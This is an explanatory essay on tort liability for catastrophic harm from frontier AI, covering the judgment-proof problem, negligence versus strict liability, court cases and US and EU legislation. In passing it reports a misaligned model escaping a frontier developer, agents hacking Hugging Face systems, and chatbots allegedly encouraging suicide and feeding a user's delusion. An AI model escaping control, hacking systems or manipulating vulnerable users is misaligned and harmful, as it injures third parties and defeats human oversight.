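# Liability for catastrophic harm from frontier AI and who bears its expected cost

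## Why a developer's own losses are smaller than the losses it risks

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their systems could contribute to disasters that cost far more than any one of these companies owns. Liability law commonly gives companies a financial reason to avoid accidents by making them pay for the harm they cause. Whether it can do so for accidents of this size depends on how much of the loss the developer would pay, since others would bear the rest.

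*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) describes two broad routes to catastrophe. People could use AI to build new biological weapons or to attack power grids and financial networks. An AI system could also cause the harm itself, if it behaves in ways its makers did not intend and they have lost control of it. For scale, the paper cites estimates of $125 billion for the damage from Hurricane Katrina and $16 trillion for the cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States. Some experts think human extinction is also possible.

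Most of the people such a disaster would hurt have no dealings with the developer. Economists call their loss an externality, which is a cost or benefit of an activity that falls on people who did not choose it and that those carrying it out do not take into account. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), a podcast interview, Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, describes AI risk in these terms, as harm to third parties outside any transaction. Friedman gives an example of a beneficial externality, tools that keep AI systems acting as their makers intend. Competitors could easily copy these tools, so no single company earns much by building them.

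Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, list catastrophic risk among the external costs of AI, alongside everyday ones such as higher electricity bills near data centres. They favour taxes, which a government can collect before anything goes wrong, whereas damages normally come due only afterwards. Much of the problem with relying on damages stems from that delay.

The expected cost of a possible loss is its size multiplied by its probability, so a 1% chance each year of a $2 billion loss has an expected cost of $20 million a year. A developer that had to bear this cost would weigh it as it does wages or rent. *The Economics of U.S. Tort Liability* (Beider and Elliott, 2003), a primer for the US Congress, states that a potential injurer should expect to pay one more dollar for each additional dollar of injury it causes. If it expects to pay less, it has too little reason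 to take precautions.

### Kinds of liability and what they are for

Tort law lets people sue for injuries and damage, including those caused by strangers. It has two main standards. Under negligence, an injurer pays only for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, the injurer pays even if it took reasonable care. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives examples of both. When a driver hits someone, the court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, not whether the trip was worth the danger to other people. But someone who blasts rock with dynamite or keeps a pet tiger pays for the resulting injuries however careful they were. Under either standard, courts ordinarily award compensatory damages, which cover the victim's loss, and sometimes add punitive damages to punish or deter.

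Under a negligence standard, victims bear the risk that remains when everyone has been careful. Strict liability shifts that risk to the injurer, who then has a reason to do less of the dangerous activity as well as to do it more carefully.

Liability compensates victims after a harm, and it deters harm beforehand because potential injurers expect to pay. A policy can do one without the other, since full compensation out of taxes would deter nobody and a fine paid to the treasury would deter injurers without compensating victims. American tort law is an expensive way to compensate people. Beider and Elliott report that claimants received on average 46 cents of each dollar that went directly into the system, and the rest went to lawyers and insurance expenses. They conclude that any justification for the system has to rest on deterrence, fairness or both. The distinction between compensation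 and deterrence matters when legislators cap liability. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 does so for accidents at American nuclear plants, and Weil argues that such a cap makes sense only if compensation is the main goal.

### The judgment-proof problem

A court can take only what a company has. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) describes an injurer as judgment-proof when it cannot pay the full damages a court could award. Harm beyond what it can pay makes no difference to it, so someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that brings $100,000 of liability exactly like one that brings $30,000. Similarly, Shavell writes, an electric utility with assets of $100 million may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, because the utility itself can lose at most $100 million.

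Write H for the harm, p for its probability and W for the wealth a court could reach. The expected cost to society is p × H. The company expects to pay

p × min(H, W)

where min(H, W) means whichever of the two is smaller. As long as H is below W, the two sums are equal. Once H passes W, the company's side stops growing.

This affects how much a company spends on safety. Let x be its spending on care and p(x) the probability of an accident, which falls as x rises, but by less with each extra dollar. The best level of care for society minimises x + p(x)H, where H is the harm an accident would cause. At that level, the last dollar of care prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm. A judgment-proof company under strict liability, if it cares only about its average result, instead minimises x + p(x)W, where W is the most it can pay. It stops spending when the last dollar reduces its expected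 payments by one dollar. If W is a tenth of H, that last dollar prevents ten dollars of expected harm, and the next would prevent almost as much.

It also affects whether the company takes up the activity at all. On Shavell's account, an activity that brings the company a benefit b is socially worth doing if b exceeds x + p(x)H. The company goes ahead whenever b exceeds x + p(x)W, which is a lower threshold because W is less than H.

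### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer has $100 billion that a court could reach, and three events could happen in any year. Suppose for now that the developer has no insurance, that it is strictly liable, and that every victim who can sue wins.

| Event | Harm | Chance per year | Expected annual cost | Developer expects to pay | Left with others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
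| A | $2 billion | 1% | $20 million | $20 million | Nothing |
| B | $1 trillion | 0.1% | $1 billion | $100 million | $900 million |
| C | The end of humanity | 0.01% | Depends on the value placed on it | Nothing | All of it |

The law works as it should for event A. The developer can pay the whole $2 billion, so it bears the whole expected cost. A measure that halved the risk would be worth $10 million a year to the developer, the same amount it would be worth to the potential victims if they had to bear the loss instead.

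Event B would cause ten times as much harm as the developer could pay for. Suppose a safety measure costing $200 million a year would halve the chance of B. It would prevent $500 million of expected harm a year but save the developer only $50 million, so the developer would have good financial reasons to turn it down.

Suppose another measure would leave the chance of B unchanged but shrink the harm from $1 trillion to $200 billion. The measure would be worth $800 million a year to the people at risk and nothing to the developer, which goes bankrupt either way. So a developer in this position has a weakened incentive to make a very large accident less likely, and no incentive to make it smaller unless it can bring the harm below $100 billion.

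The expected damages for event C are zero, not the $10 million a year (0.01% of $100 billion) that the formula would give, because extinction would leave no court and no one to sue. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, calls this an "extreme judgment-proof problem". The developer's owners and staff would also die, which gives them a reason for caution apart from liability law. But their own lives are a tiny part of what they would be risking, even without counting people not yet born.

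Negligence can do better than strict liability here. Shavell points out that a company that takes due care escapes liability entirely under negligence, whereas under strict liability care only makes a payment less likely. Suppose a measure costs $80 million a year and halves the chance of B. Under strict liability it saves the developer only $50 million in expected damages, so the developer declines. If a court would treat the measure as part of reasonable care under negligence, skipping it exposes the developer to $100 million in expected damages and adopting it removes them all, so the developer adopts it. This works only if the court knows which precautions to demand. Even then, victims bear all of the remaining risk, which is half the original, or $500 million a year in expected harm. The developer also has no reason to ask whether it should run the system at all.

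### How well the formula describes real companies

Companies sometimes run out of money to pay the people they have injured. Beider and Elliott cite RAND researchers who counted 67 bankruptcies connected with asbestos claims through 2002, up from three through 1982. Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) also reports that studies of environmental liability have found strong signs of the judgment-proof effect, in which companies take less care because they lack the assets to pay for all the harm they might cause.

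But he doubts that it is the main problem for the largest AI companies. He asked which of them could survive an unexpected bill of $20 billion. In mid-2025 he thought Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could, while several start-ups would probably go bankrupt. OpenAI and Anthropic were somewhere in between, because their survival depended largely on whether their investors would put in more money. These companies have grown a great deal since. He concluded that other pressures, such as the race for market share, distort decisions more. But he chose $20 billion because it is roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. Event B is fifty times larger, and at that size it is much harder to dispute Friedman's claim that no single AI company could pay for a big enough catastrophe.

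Trout also objects that the model counts only the money a company has now, whereas owners also lose future profits in a bankruptcy, and people care about things besides money. This is a fair point, and part of it can be quantified. Suppose the developer in the example is worth a further $200 billion that no court could collect, because it consists of the know-how of staff who would leave. Event B would destroy that too. The owners' expected loss from B would then be $300 million a year instead of $100 million. This would strengthen their incentive, but the loss would still be less than a third of the expected harm, and the extra $200 million would not compensate victims.

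A smaller complication is that the money a company spends on care might have gone to a court judgment anyway if an accident bankrupted it, so each dollar of care costs the company slightly less than a dollar. Trout credits the point to the economist T. Randolph Beard and notes, following Shavell, that it matters less when accidents are rarer. With a 0.1% chance of bankruptcy, the discount is about a tenth of a cent on each dollar.

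The formula also leaves out the chance that a liable company never has to pay because nobody proves its part in the harm. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, object that other writers have treated this as the same problem as insolvency. Failure of proof weakens deterrence for harms of every size, while insolvency does so only for harms above W. If victims of event A could prove their case only half the time, the developer would expect to pay $10 million a year instead of $20 million, although it could easily afford the full amount. This is a real concern with AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that harms can be hard to trace to particular design choices, and that developers, application builders, deployers and users share responsibility.

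### Who pays in law and who pays in the end

When a court orders a company to pay damages, the cost often falls on other people. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Who Pays for Tort Liability Claims?* (2002) applies a principle from the economics of taxation, that only people can bear a burden, no matter who makes the payment. They bear the cost of damages through higher prices, lower wages or smaller returns on investment. Insurers often pay the damages and collect the money for this in premiums. Trout cites an estimate that liability insurers make about 90% of all payments to tort victims.

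After event A, the developer's shareholders would probably bear most of the $2 billion loss at first, and customers and staff might bear some of it later. After event B, the shareholders would lose the $100 billion that a court could reach, and many staff would lose their jobs. The victims and their insurers would bear the other $900 billion of the loss, unless a government moved part of it to taxpayers.

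For the most part, liability still deters a company that can pass its costs on to customers. If the expected cost of accidents raises the price of a risky system, people buy less of it, and a safer rival gains an advantage. Weil counts on customers paying part of the cost through higher prices. He argues that if faster AI development is worth its risks, developers and customers should be willing to pay for both the development and the risks. The problem with event B is that the price leaves out $900 million a year of expected harm.

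Potential victims can also pay for their own protection. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, warns that strict liability could leave them worse off if it makes insuring themselves against injury much more expensive and improves safety too little to offset the added cost.

Finally, the people who run a company don't pay for its losses with their own money. Shareholders normally aren't liable for a company's debts, so they can lose only what they invested. Executives and engineers risk their jobs, their reputations and any shares they hold, and their goals may be quite different from the owners'. Trout guesses that neither Sam Altman of OpenAI nor Elon Musk of xAI would act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash against a major accident. He also observes that managers hold their posts for only a few years and answer to investors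 every quarter, which makes very rare accidents easy to neglect. In the example, an executive who stays for four years has a 99.6% chance of leaving before event B happens.

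## What victims must prove in court, and the case for liability without fault

In the United States, victims of an AI accident could not count on the developer being strictly liable or on winning if they sued, both of which the worked example assumed. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) finds that negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law. A victim therefore has to show that the developer was careless and that its system caused the harm.

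Each state has its own body of tort law, which judges have mostly made case by case. *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey, 2024), a primer from the research institute RAND, concludes that careless developers could owe a great deal under this law, but that how courts will apply it to AI is hard to predict. After a large accident, a developer might face suits in many states at once, under different rules.

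### The steps of a negligence claim

The person suing, the plaintiff, must first show that the developer owed a duty of care. This is usually easy for physical injury and property damage, because a company owes this duty to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, whether or not they have a contract with it (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, 2024). The duty is much narrower for lost money and emotional distress. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer whose carelessness leads its AI sales agent to defraud a customer. Under existing negligence law, the customer would have no claim against the developer. He wants courts to close this gap by requiring developers to take care not to release AI agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional wrongs if a person did them.

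The plaintiff must then show a breach, a failure to take reasonable care. According to AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability*, courts consider how foreseeable the risk was, how serious the harm could be and how burdensome the missing safeguard would have been. This is close to comparing the cost of a precaution with the expected cost of going without it. A court that compared them correctly would require the $200 million measure against event B in the worked example. But the developer would still have a financial reason to skip it, because bankruptcy limits its expected damages from B to $100 million a year.

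Courts also usually treat skipping a precaution that most of the industry takes as strong evidence of negligence. The RAND primer recommends that developers test models for dangerous capabilities, train them to behave safely, monitor how people use them and protect the model weights (the numbers that encode what a model has learned) from theft. However, following common practice is not a complete defence. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Going without one was common, but a receiver cost little compared with the cargo at stake, and the court found a breach.

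After proving breach, the plaintiff must prove causation by tracing the injury to the developer's model and to the particular failure of care. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that if a criminal uses an AI system to steal someone's bank password, the victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone whose system it was. Even a victim who finds out will lose if the criminal would have succeeded even with the missing safeguard in place. *Holding AI Accountable* (Lior, 2024) considers whether existing doctrines, including market-share liability, can handle AI cases. Courts have used market-share liability to make the producers of an identical drug pay in proportion to their sales when patients could not tell whose pills they had taken. The doctrine seems a poor fit for AI because models differ, and one developer may have installed a safeguard that another left out.

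In many catastrophe scenarios the direct cause is someone else's crime, such as a terrorist's use of a model to make a biological weapon. Most American courts hold a defendant liable for negligently enabling such a crime if it was reasonably foreseeable. Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey expect the precautions that leading developers already take against misuse to count as evidence that they could foresee it. But a developer could argue that the crime was unforeseeable because nothing like it had happened before. Judges also have considerable freedom in deciding what was foreseeable. Some have shielded gun makers from liability for foreseeable shootings because they thought it would be bad policy, while judges in other states have taken a different approach. States could easily divide over AI in the same way.

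Finally, the loss has to be one for which courts award damages, and they normally don't award them for damage to an election. Judges also sometimes limit a company's liability for very large harms because they think "enormous" or "indeterminate" liability would be unfair. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, gives an example in which the chain of events is too indirect for any court to plausibly make Meta pay. Meta publishes a model, Chinese companies learn from it and catch up, and OpenAI feels pressure to move faster and releases a system that hurts people.

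In event B, much of the $1 trillion might consist of lost business, for which many victims could recover nothing. Suppose courts awarded damages for only $300 billion. The developer would still lose all of its $100 billion, so its incentives would stay the same. Victims with valid claims would recover a third of their losses on average, and everyone else would get nothing.

The vast majority of viable tort claims settle before judgment, and the rest can take years or even decades. Courts therefore clarify the law slowly, although the prospect of a long and expensive lawsuit can make a company more careful.

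### Dividing blame among developer, deployer and user

Several companies may have worked on a model before it hurts someone. Ramakrishnan imagines a university that obtains the weights of a developer's model and carelessly trains it further to diagnose rare diseases. The model then misdiagnoses a patient. He thinks the university may properly be liable, but that no court would make the developer pay unless the developer had some reason to expect carelessness. It can also be hard to establish who made the mistake. Kierans and colleagues report that when doctors use AI, injured patients struggle to show whether the provider was careless or part of the AI system malfunctioned, even though a doctor supervised the decision.

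The division of blame affects the developer's incentives. If a court blamed the developer for 40% of event A and a deployer for the other 60%, the developer's expected payment would fall from $20 million a year to $8 million. This could be sensible if the deployer were better placed to prevent the accident and could pay its $1.2 billion share. But a small deployer could not pay that much, and neither could most criminals. Some states allow victims to collect the whole award from any liable party, which would leave the developer to cover what the others can't pay. Other states limit each party to its own share, so victims would bear the shortfall.

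Kierans and colleagues argue that developers should remain responsible for harm that others do with their systems. They point to nuclear operators, who are liable for harm caused by third parties if they fail to provide adequate security. Ramakrishnan replies that a general-purpose model has far more possible uses than anyone could foresee or insure. A model that greatly speeds up sending emails also helps people who send malicious software, and he finds it implausible that the developer should pay for this just because it released the model.

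How strict liability should be depends heavily on how much control the developer has kept. When a model runs on the developer's own computers, the developer can watch for misuse, correct faults and cut off users. After it publishes the weights, it can do none of these things, and anyone with modest technical skill can remove the safeguards. The decision to publish is then the developer's last chance to take care, so it makes sense to examine that decision strictly. A strict rule would not by itself settle how to divide the costs, because a court or legislature would still have to decide which companies it covers.

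### Stricter rules that courts already have

Products liability makes manufacturers and sellers pay for injuries from defective products. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe it as a mixture of strict and negligence-like rules that varies from state to state, although people often call it strict. It is strict about manufacturing defects, such as a faulty part in one car. But a flaw in an AI model usually exists in every copy, so a victim would probably have to show that the design was defective. Under one test, a design is defective if the product was less safe than consumers could legitimately expect, no matter how careful the maker was.

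Courts have not agreed on whether an AI model is a product. According to Ramakrishnan, as of 2026 no state court had clearly resolved whether even ordinary software is one. Products liability also generally covers only things that a company has sold or distributed commercially. It would not cover a model that caused harm while its developer was using it internally, a model that spies stole, or many of the models that developers give away. Several of the worst scenarios begin in one of these ways.

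The rule for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite, does not require a sale. Courts consider how large the risk is, whether care can reduce it, and how valuable and common the activity is. Van der Merwe and colleagues think a court could conceivably put frontier AI development in this category, since only a few companies do it and the harm could be very large. However, courts rarely add activities to the category, and they generally apply the rule to people who use dangerous things, not to those who sell them. The American Law Institute, a body of lawyers and judges, publishes influential summaries of tort law, and the latest version excludes any activity in common use from the category. Ramakrishnan expects many more developers to acquire dangerous capabilities soon. Their activity would then look less abnormal to a court, even if it were no safer.

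A legislature could ignore these obstacles and impose strict liability for particular capabilities. Ramakrishnan doubts that anyone could choose those capabilities well. A model that can attack a power grid on its own is more dangerous than one that finds flaws in complicated code, which is more dangerous than one that finds flaws in simple code. Because these capabilities differ only in how much risk they bring, he argues, deciding where strict liability should begin requires the same judgment that a court makes under negligence. That is true, but a legislature would make the judgment once and in advance, as it does with speed limits, so developers would know which capabilities carried strict liability.

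The Institute has since begun a project on civil liability for AI. The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* lists Mark Geistfeld and Ramakrishnan as the project's reporters, the scholars who draft its text.

### What courts have decided so far

The first large group of tort suits over general-purpose models mostly involves chatbots and vulnerable users. Ramakrishnan's article, which cites material from as late as June 2026, records the following steps in those suits.

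| Suit | Court | Latest step recorded |
|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* and four related suits | Florida, Texas, Colorado and New York | Judge refused to dismiss *Garcia* in 2025; settlement of all five reported in January 2026 |
| *Raine v. OpenAI* | California state court | Complaint filed in August 2025 |
| Seven further suits against OpenAI | California state court | Complaints filed in November 2025 |
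| *First County Bank v. OpenAI Foundation* | California state court | Complaint filed in December 2025 |
| *St. Clair v. X.AI Holdings* | Federal court in New York | Amended complaint filed in January 2026 |

The ruling in *Garcia* let the case continue without finding the company at fault. Ramakrishnan treats the ruling as some early evidence that plaintiffs will be able to reach a jury when a chatbot has behaved very badly. The case settled before a jury could consider it, and he records no verdict in any of the suits.

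These cases are very different from a catastrophe. In *Raine*, the plaintiffs allege that a chatbot encouraged a minor to kill himself. There is one victim, the model is known, and the conversation records what it wrote. The developer could also afford to pay damages. *First County Bank* is a little closer to a catastrophe, since the person who died had not been using the chatbot. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT confirmed a man's delusion that his mother was conspiring to kill him, and that he then killed her. None of these suits will show how a court would treat a terrorist's use of a model against thousands of strangers, or a model that escaped during testing. Ramakrishnan reports that the first known case of a misaligned model escaping from a frontier developer and causing mischief outside it has recently come to light.

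### Where negligence falls short

Weil has long argued for a stricter rule. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he says current law fails to deter AI risk in two main ways, by requiring victims to prove negligence and by limiting punitive damages. To prove negligence, a victim normally has to identify something the developer should have done differently. If a developer runs every test its rivals use, then releases a model that causes event B through a flaw none of the tests could have found, the developer would probably owe nothing. It could have prevented the accident by waiting or by not building the model, but courts rarely ask whether a company should have done either.

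A negligence rule encourages developers to use established precautions but does little to encourage them to invent better ones. This is a serious problem in AI because, as Weil stresses, nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable systems safe. A strictly liable developer would benefit from any new technique that made accidents less likely, even if no court would have required it.

Negligence might also cover the decision to release a model. Ramakrishnan argues that developers need a stronger justification for releasing models with more dangerous capabilities, so a jury could in principle find that the release itself was careless. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest a duty to deliberate properly about catastrophic risks before developing, storing or releasing a powerful model. But to judge the release of a general-purpose model, a jury would need to weigh all its benefits against a small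 chance of disaster. Proving that a company left out a particular safeguard is much easier, so plaintiffs' lawyers have a good reason to argue that instead.

Most of the evidence about safeguards is in the developer's files. Plaintiffs can demand documents during a lawsuit, but this costs money and adds uncertainty, which lowers the settlement they can expect. In the previous section's example, liability for negligence led the developer to adopt an $80 million measure because skipping it would have brought $100 million a year in expected damages. If victims could prove the breach only half the time, expected damages would fall to $50 million a year, and the developer would save money by skipping the measure.

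Ramakrishnan proposes a malfunction rule to help plaintiffs. If a model had plainly gone wrong, for instance by urging a user to commit suicide, the jury could infer without other proof that the developer was careless. A stronger version would make the developer prove that it took care. This would remove much of strict liability's advantage in such cases. It would help less after a catastrophe caused by misuse, because a model that gives a terrorist the instructions he asked for has not malfunctioned in any obvious way.

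A negligence rule can also discourage developers from looking for dangers, because a company that investigates a risk and writes down what it finds may be creating evidence against itself. Ramakrishnan finds this especially disturbing because society relies so heavily on developers to discover what their systems can do. Strict liability would reduce the problem, since victims would no longer need to prove carelessness, but the same documents could still help them prove causation or justify punitive damages.

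### Safety records as evidence

Kierans and colleagues propose that developers keep much fuller records, documenting their tests, the unexpected capabilities they discover during training and their reasons for accepting particular risks. For every major release, developers would also write a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe. Independent auditors would check the records, as they do with aircraft software, and an internal safety board would have the power to stop development.

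Kierans and colleagues argue that American courts can already give legal force to risk management practices that no statute requires. The AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology is voluntary, but a court could use it as evidence of what reasonable care involves, especially against a company that has publicly promised to follow such standards. A companion document recommends having a plan to halt development or deployment if a system poses an unacceptable risk. According to Kierans and colleagues, many frontier developers appeared to have no such plan and so were already in breach of a duty of care.

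This goes too far, because a missing plan makes a company liable only if someone is hurt and the plan would have prevented it. The framework also lets companies apply it to suit their own needs, which makes it harder to argue that any one item is compulsory. The tugboat case is an imperfect precedent too, since a radio receiver was cheap and halting a frontier model could cost a developer billions.

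Kierans and colleagues also argue that good records protect developers by showing that they took care. This is probably right for careful developers, but one that found a serious risk and released the model anyway would be better off in court without the records, which are the ones victims would most need. Voluntary documentation is therefore unlikely to be enough. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest that legislatures could require companies to investigate and document risks, or make doing so count as evidence of care.

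### A gap-filler or the centrepiece

In a May 2024 article on the website Lawfare, Van der Merwe and colleagues see tort law as useful mainly until proper regulation arrives, and as a supplement to it afterwards. They note that tort law already applies to every developer, that courts can judge each case on its facts, and that a company would find it harder to influence many courts than one agency. But if they had to choose between the two, they would probably choose regulation.

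Weil replied in the same publication that August. He thinks liability should be the centrepiece because it deals directly with the main problem, which is that developers impose risks on others without paying for them. A tax could do the same in theory, as it can for carbon emissions, but nobody can measure how much risk a particular decision by an AI company adds. He expects actual harm to be easier to trace to the company responsible. A jury can also learn from how the system failed, whereas regulators have to decide what is safe before anything has gone wrong. He adds that regulators are good at enforcing existing precautions but poor at making companies find new ones.

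Van der Merwe and colleagues raise several difficulties for liability, and Weil has an answer to most of them. They worry that courts lack the technical expertise to judge reasonable care in AI development, but Weil points out that courts would not have to judge it under strict liability. They also expect tort law to develop too slowly. Weil wants legislatures to set the rules in advance, since companies respond to the liability they expect as well as to damages already awarded. For harms too large to pay for, he would use punitive damages after smaller accidents that could have been much worse.

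They also fear that the most reckless developers will underestimate the danger most. A developer that believed the chance of event A to be 0.1% instead of 1% would expect to pay $2 million a year, not $20 million, and would choose its precautions accordingly. Weil proposes compulsory insurance so that a more cautious insurer would set the price of the risk.

These are reasonable answers, but nearly all of them require new legislation or a major change in how courts award damages. Van der Merwe and colleagues mostly assessed existing law, and they too wanted legislatures to improve it, so the two sides are closer than "gap-filler" and "centrepiece" suggest. Weil accepts that his approach would work badly if catastrophes came without smaller accidents first, if foreign courts did not enforce American judgments, or if governments took over AI development. He also thinks some regulation may be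 needed to protect powerful models from foreign governments' hackers and to control the publication of model weights.

Strict liability would spare the victim only the need to prove carelessness. The victim would still have to prove causation, and the developer could still go bankrupt. By 2026, Ramakrishnan was arguing more insistently that liability was not enough. He called for government bodies or neutral experts with the power to make sure developers investigate and reduce risks, partly because the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from doing so on their own.

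### Benefits that developers do not capture

Many people benefit from AI without paying the developer, or pay much less than it is worth to them. Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability is inefficient for activities like this because it makes a company pay for all the harm it does while it receives only part of the benefit.

Suppose a medical advice feature produces $30 million a year in benefits, of which the developer receives $10 million, and causes $20 million a year in expected harm despite reasonable care. Society gains a net $10 million a year. Under strict liability, the developer would lose $10 million and withdraw the feature. Under negligence, it would keep the feature, because it would not be liable for harm that reasonable care could not prevent. Ramakrishnan thinks something like this has probably happened with vaccines, which some manufacturers stopped making or underproduced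 because of liability.

Weil would solve the problem with subsidies. If some kinds of AI development benefit the public, the government can fund them through grants, tax credits or prizes, and still make developers pay for the harm they cause. Ramakrishnan notes that Shavell has also recommended combining strict liability with subsidies, but doubts that this would work for general-purpose models. A developer has to decide how freely its model should answer a question about safe doses of a common medicine, or whether it should write code that someone could misuse. A general subsidy would not change these decisions, because the developer would receive the money whether the model answered or refused, but would be liable only if the model answered. The government would need to subsidise particular answers in particular circumstances, which no legislature is likely to attempt.

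This is a good argument against making developers strictly liable for every injury that involves their models. Weil's reply is more convincing where a developer can make a system safer without making it much less useful, because strict liability would then mostly encourage it to do so. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, a post in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, raises a broader worry that tort liability could abruptly stop the growth that software has brought to the American economy. The post also warns that the standard of care for software is hard to define, which counts against negligence more than against strict liability.

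The objection is weaker for very large accidents, because bankruptcy limits what the developer pays. Under strict liability, the developer in the worked example expects to pay $100 million a year for event B, a tenth of the expected harm. If it receives more than a tenth of the benefits of the activity that causes the risk, it still has too much reason to go ahead. Bankruptcy doesn't reduce what it pays for event A, so the objection applies there in full.

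A developer that gives its model away may well receive less than a tenth. Ramakrishnan uses the example of a published model that is very good at finding security flaws. Criminals could use it to attack computer systems, but defenders could use it to repair those systems first, and they might owe the developer nothing. He therefore opposes strict liability even for dangerous capabilities, and would have courts ask whether the developer was justified in releasing the model.

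## Laws that widen, cap or waive developers' liability

The Trump administration would rather rely on existing liability law than write new rules for AI. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, have argued that existing law would be more effective. But Eastland reports that legal experts doubt this law is strong enough, and that few precedents show who pays when an AI agent does damage or how careful its developer must be.

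A legislature could settle much of this by creating a new claim for victims, making existing claims easier to prove, fining companies, capping damages or giving companies a defence. Congress could also override state laws. As of early December 2026, the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois relied mainly on fines, and Congress had passed none of the federal bills described below. Any bill it does not pass before its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

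### New claims for victims

The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill from September 2025, would let victims sue AI developers in federal court under rules like those for defective products. Barnes & Thornburg's *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?* (2026) lists design defects, failure to warn and breach of an express warranty among the grounds for suing. Individuals, groups of victims, the US Attorney General and state attorneys general could sue. The bill covers many kinds of AI systems, not just frontier models, and sets no minimum amount of harm.

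The bill would settle whether an AI model counts as a product, but it would not make developers pay for every accident. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* notes that one way for plaintiffs to win would be to show that a reasonable alternative design was available. That would be hard if a model caused event B through a flaw nobody knew how to find.

Senator Marsha Blackburn's Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft from March 2026, goes further. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026) explains that victims could sue for negligence, strict liability or breach of warranty. They would not have to prove that a better design existed if the actual design was "manifestly unreasonable". They could claim for financial harm, which negligence law often excludes, as well as for injury and property damage. If a developer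 and a deployer both contributed to the harm, victims could collect the full amount from either.

Allowing more kinds of claim doesn't give a bankrupt company more money to pay them. In the earlier version of event B, courts awarded damages for $300 billion of the $1 trillion loss, so the developer's $100 billion covered a third of each valid claim. If victims could claim for the whole $1 trillion, the same $100 billion would cover a tenth of each claim. People with injuries or damaged property would recover less because they would share the money with people claiming for financial losses. Wider claims would do more to deter accidents like event A, which the developer can pay for in full, than accidents like event B.

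Two proposals from October 2026 deal with AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. Both followed a series of break-ins by agents, including one in which OpenAI's agents compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The AI Agent Accountability Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, would make a developer liable if it knew or had reason to know that its agent could hack but failed to install reasonable safeguards. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* reports that this liability would be criminal as well as civil. Operators would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage, and federal and state attorneys general could seek injunctions against developers and operators.

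For developers, this is close to a negligence rule for one dangerous capability. Because hacking is already a crime, it is easier to decide that this capability deserves special treatment. But a developer could escape liability if it had no reason to know what its agent could do, so it has little incentive to find out.

Representative Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October. The bill would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose agents harm them, according to Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) groups it with the Hawley-Murphy bill as a way to create legal claims over hacking.

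Developers can use contracts to move costs to their customers. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes terms from a major AI provider that make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Such a term can't take away the right of someone outside the contract to sue the provider. But if the contract also makes the customer reimburse the provider, the customer pays, at least until it runs out of money. Blackburn's draft would stop companies from enforcing terms that unreasonably limit their liability.

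### Easier proof in the European Union

The European Union widened its product liability law in 2024 by adopting a revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether a customer installs it or uses it over the internet. A victim has to prove a defect, harm and a causal link, but not carelessness. The directive does not cover free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

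The directive also makes defects and causal links easier to prove. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. When technical complexity makes a defect or a causal link excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume either or both if the claimant shows that they are likely. The company can try to rebut these presumptions. These rules would help a victim who knows that an AI system failed but can't explain how.

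Under another provision, a company's liability to the victim does not shrink when someone else, such as a hacker, also contributed to the harm. But the company can escape liability if no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. EU countries may remove this defence in some circumstances. Where it remains, it could protect frontier developers from liability for the kind of flaw that strict liability would otherwise give them the most reason to look for.

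The previous directive, from 1985, allowed countries to cap a company's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical defective items, at no less than €70 million. The revised directive removes that option. Removing the cap makes no difference to event B's losses beyond the point where the developer goes bankrupt, but it could greatly increase what the developer pays for event A. A country that set its cap at the old minimum could have limited the developer's payment to less than a twentieth of a $2 billion loss consisting of deaths and injuries.

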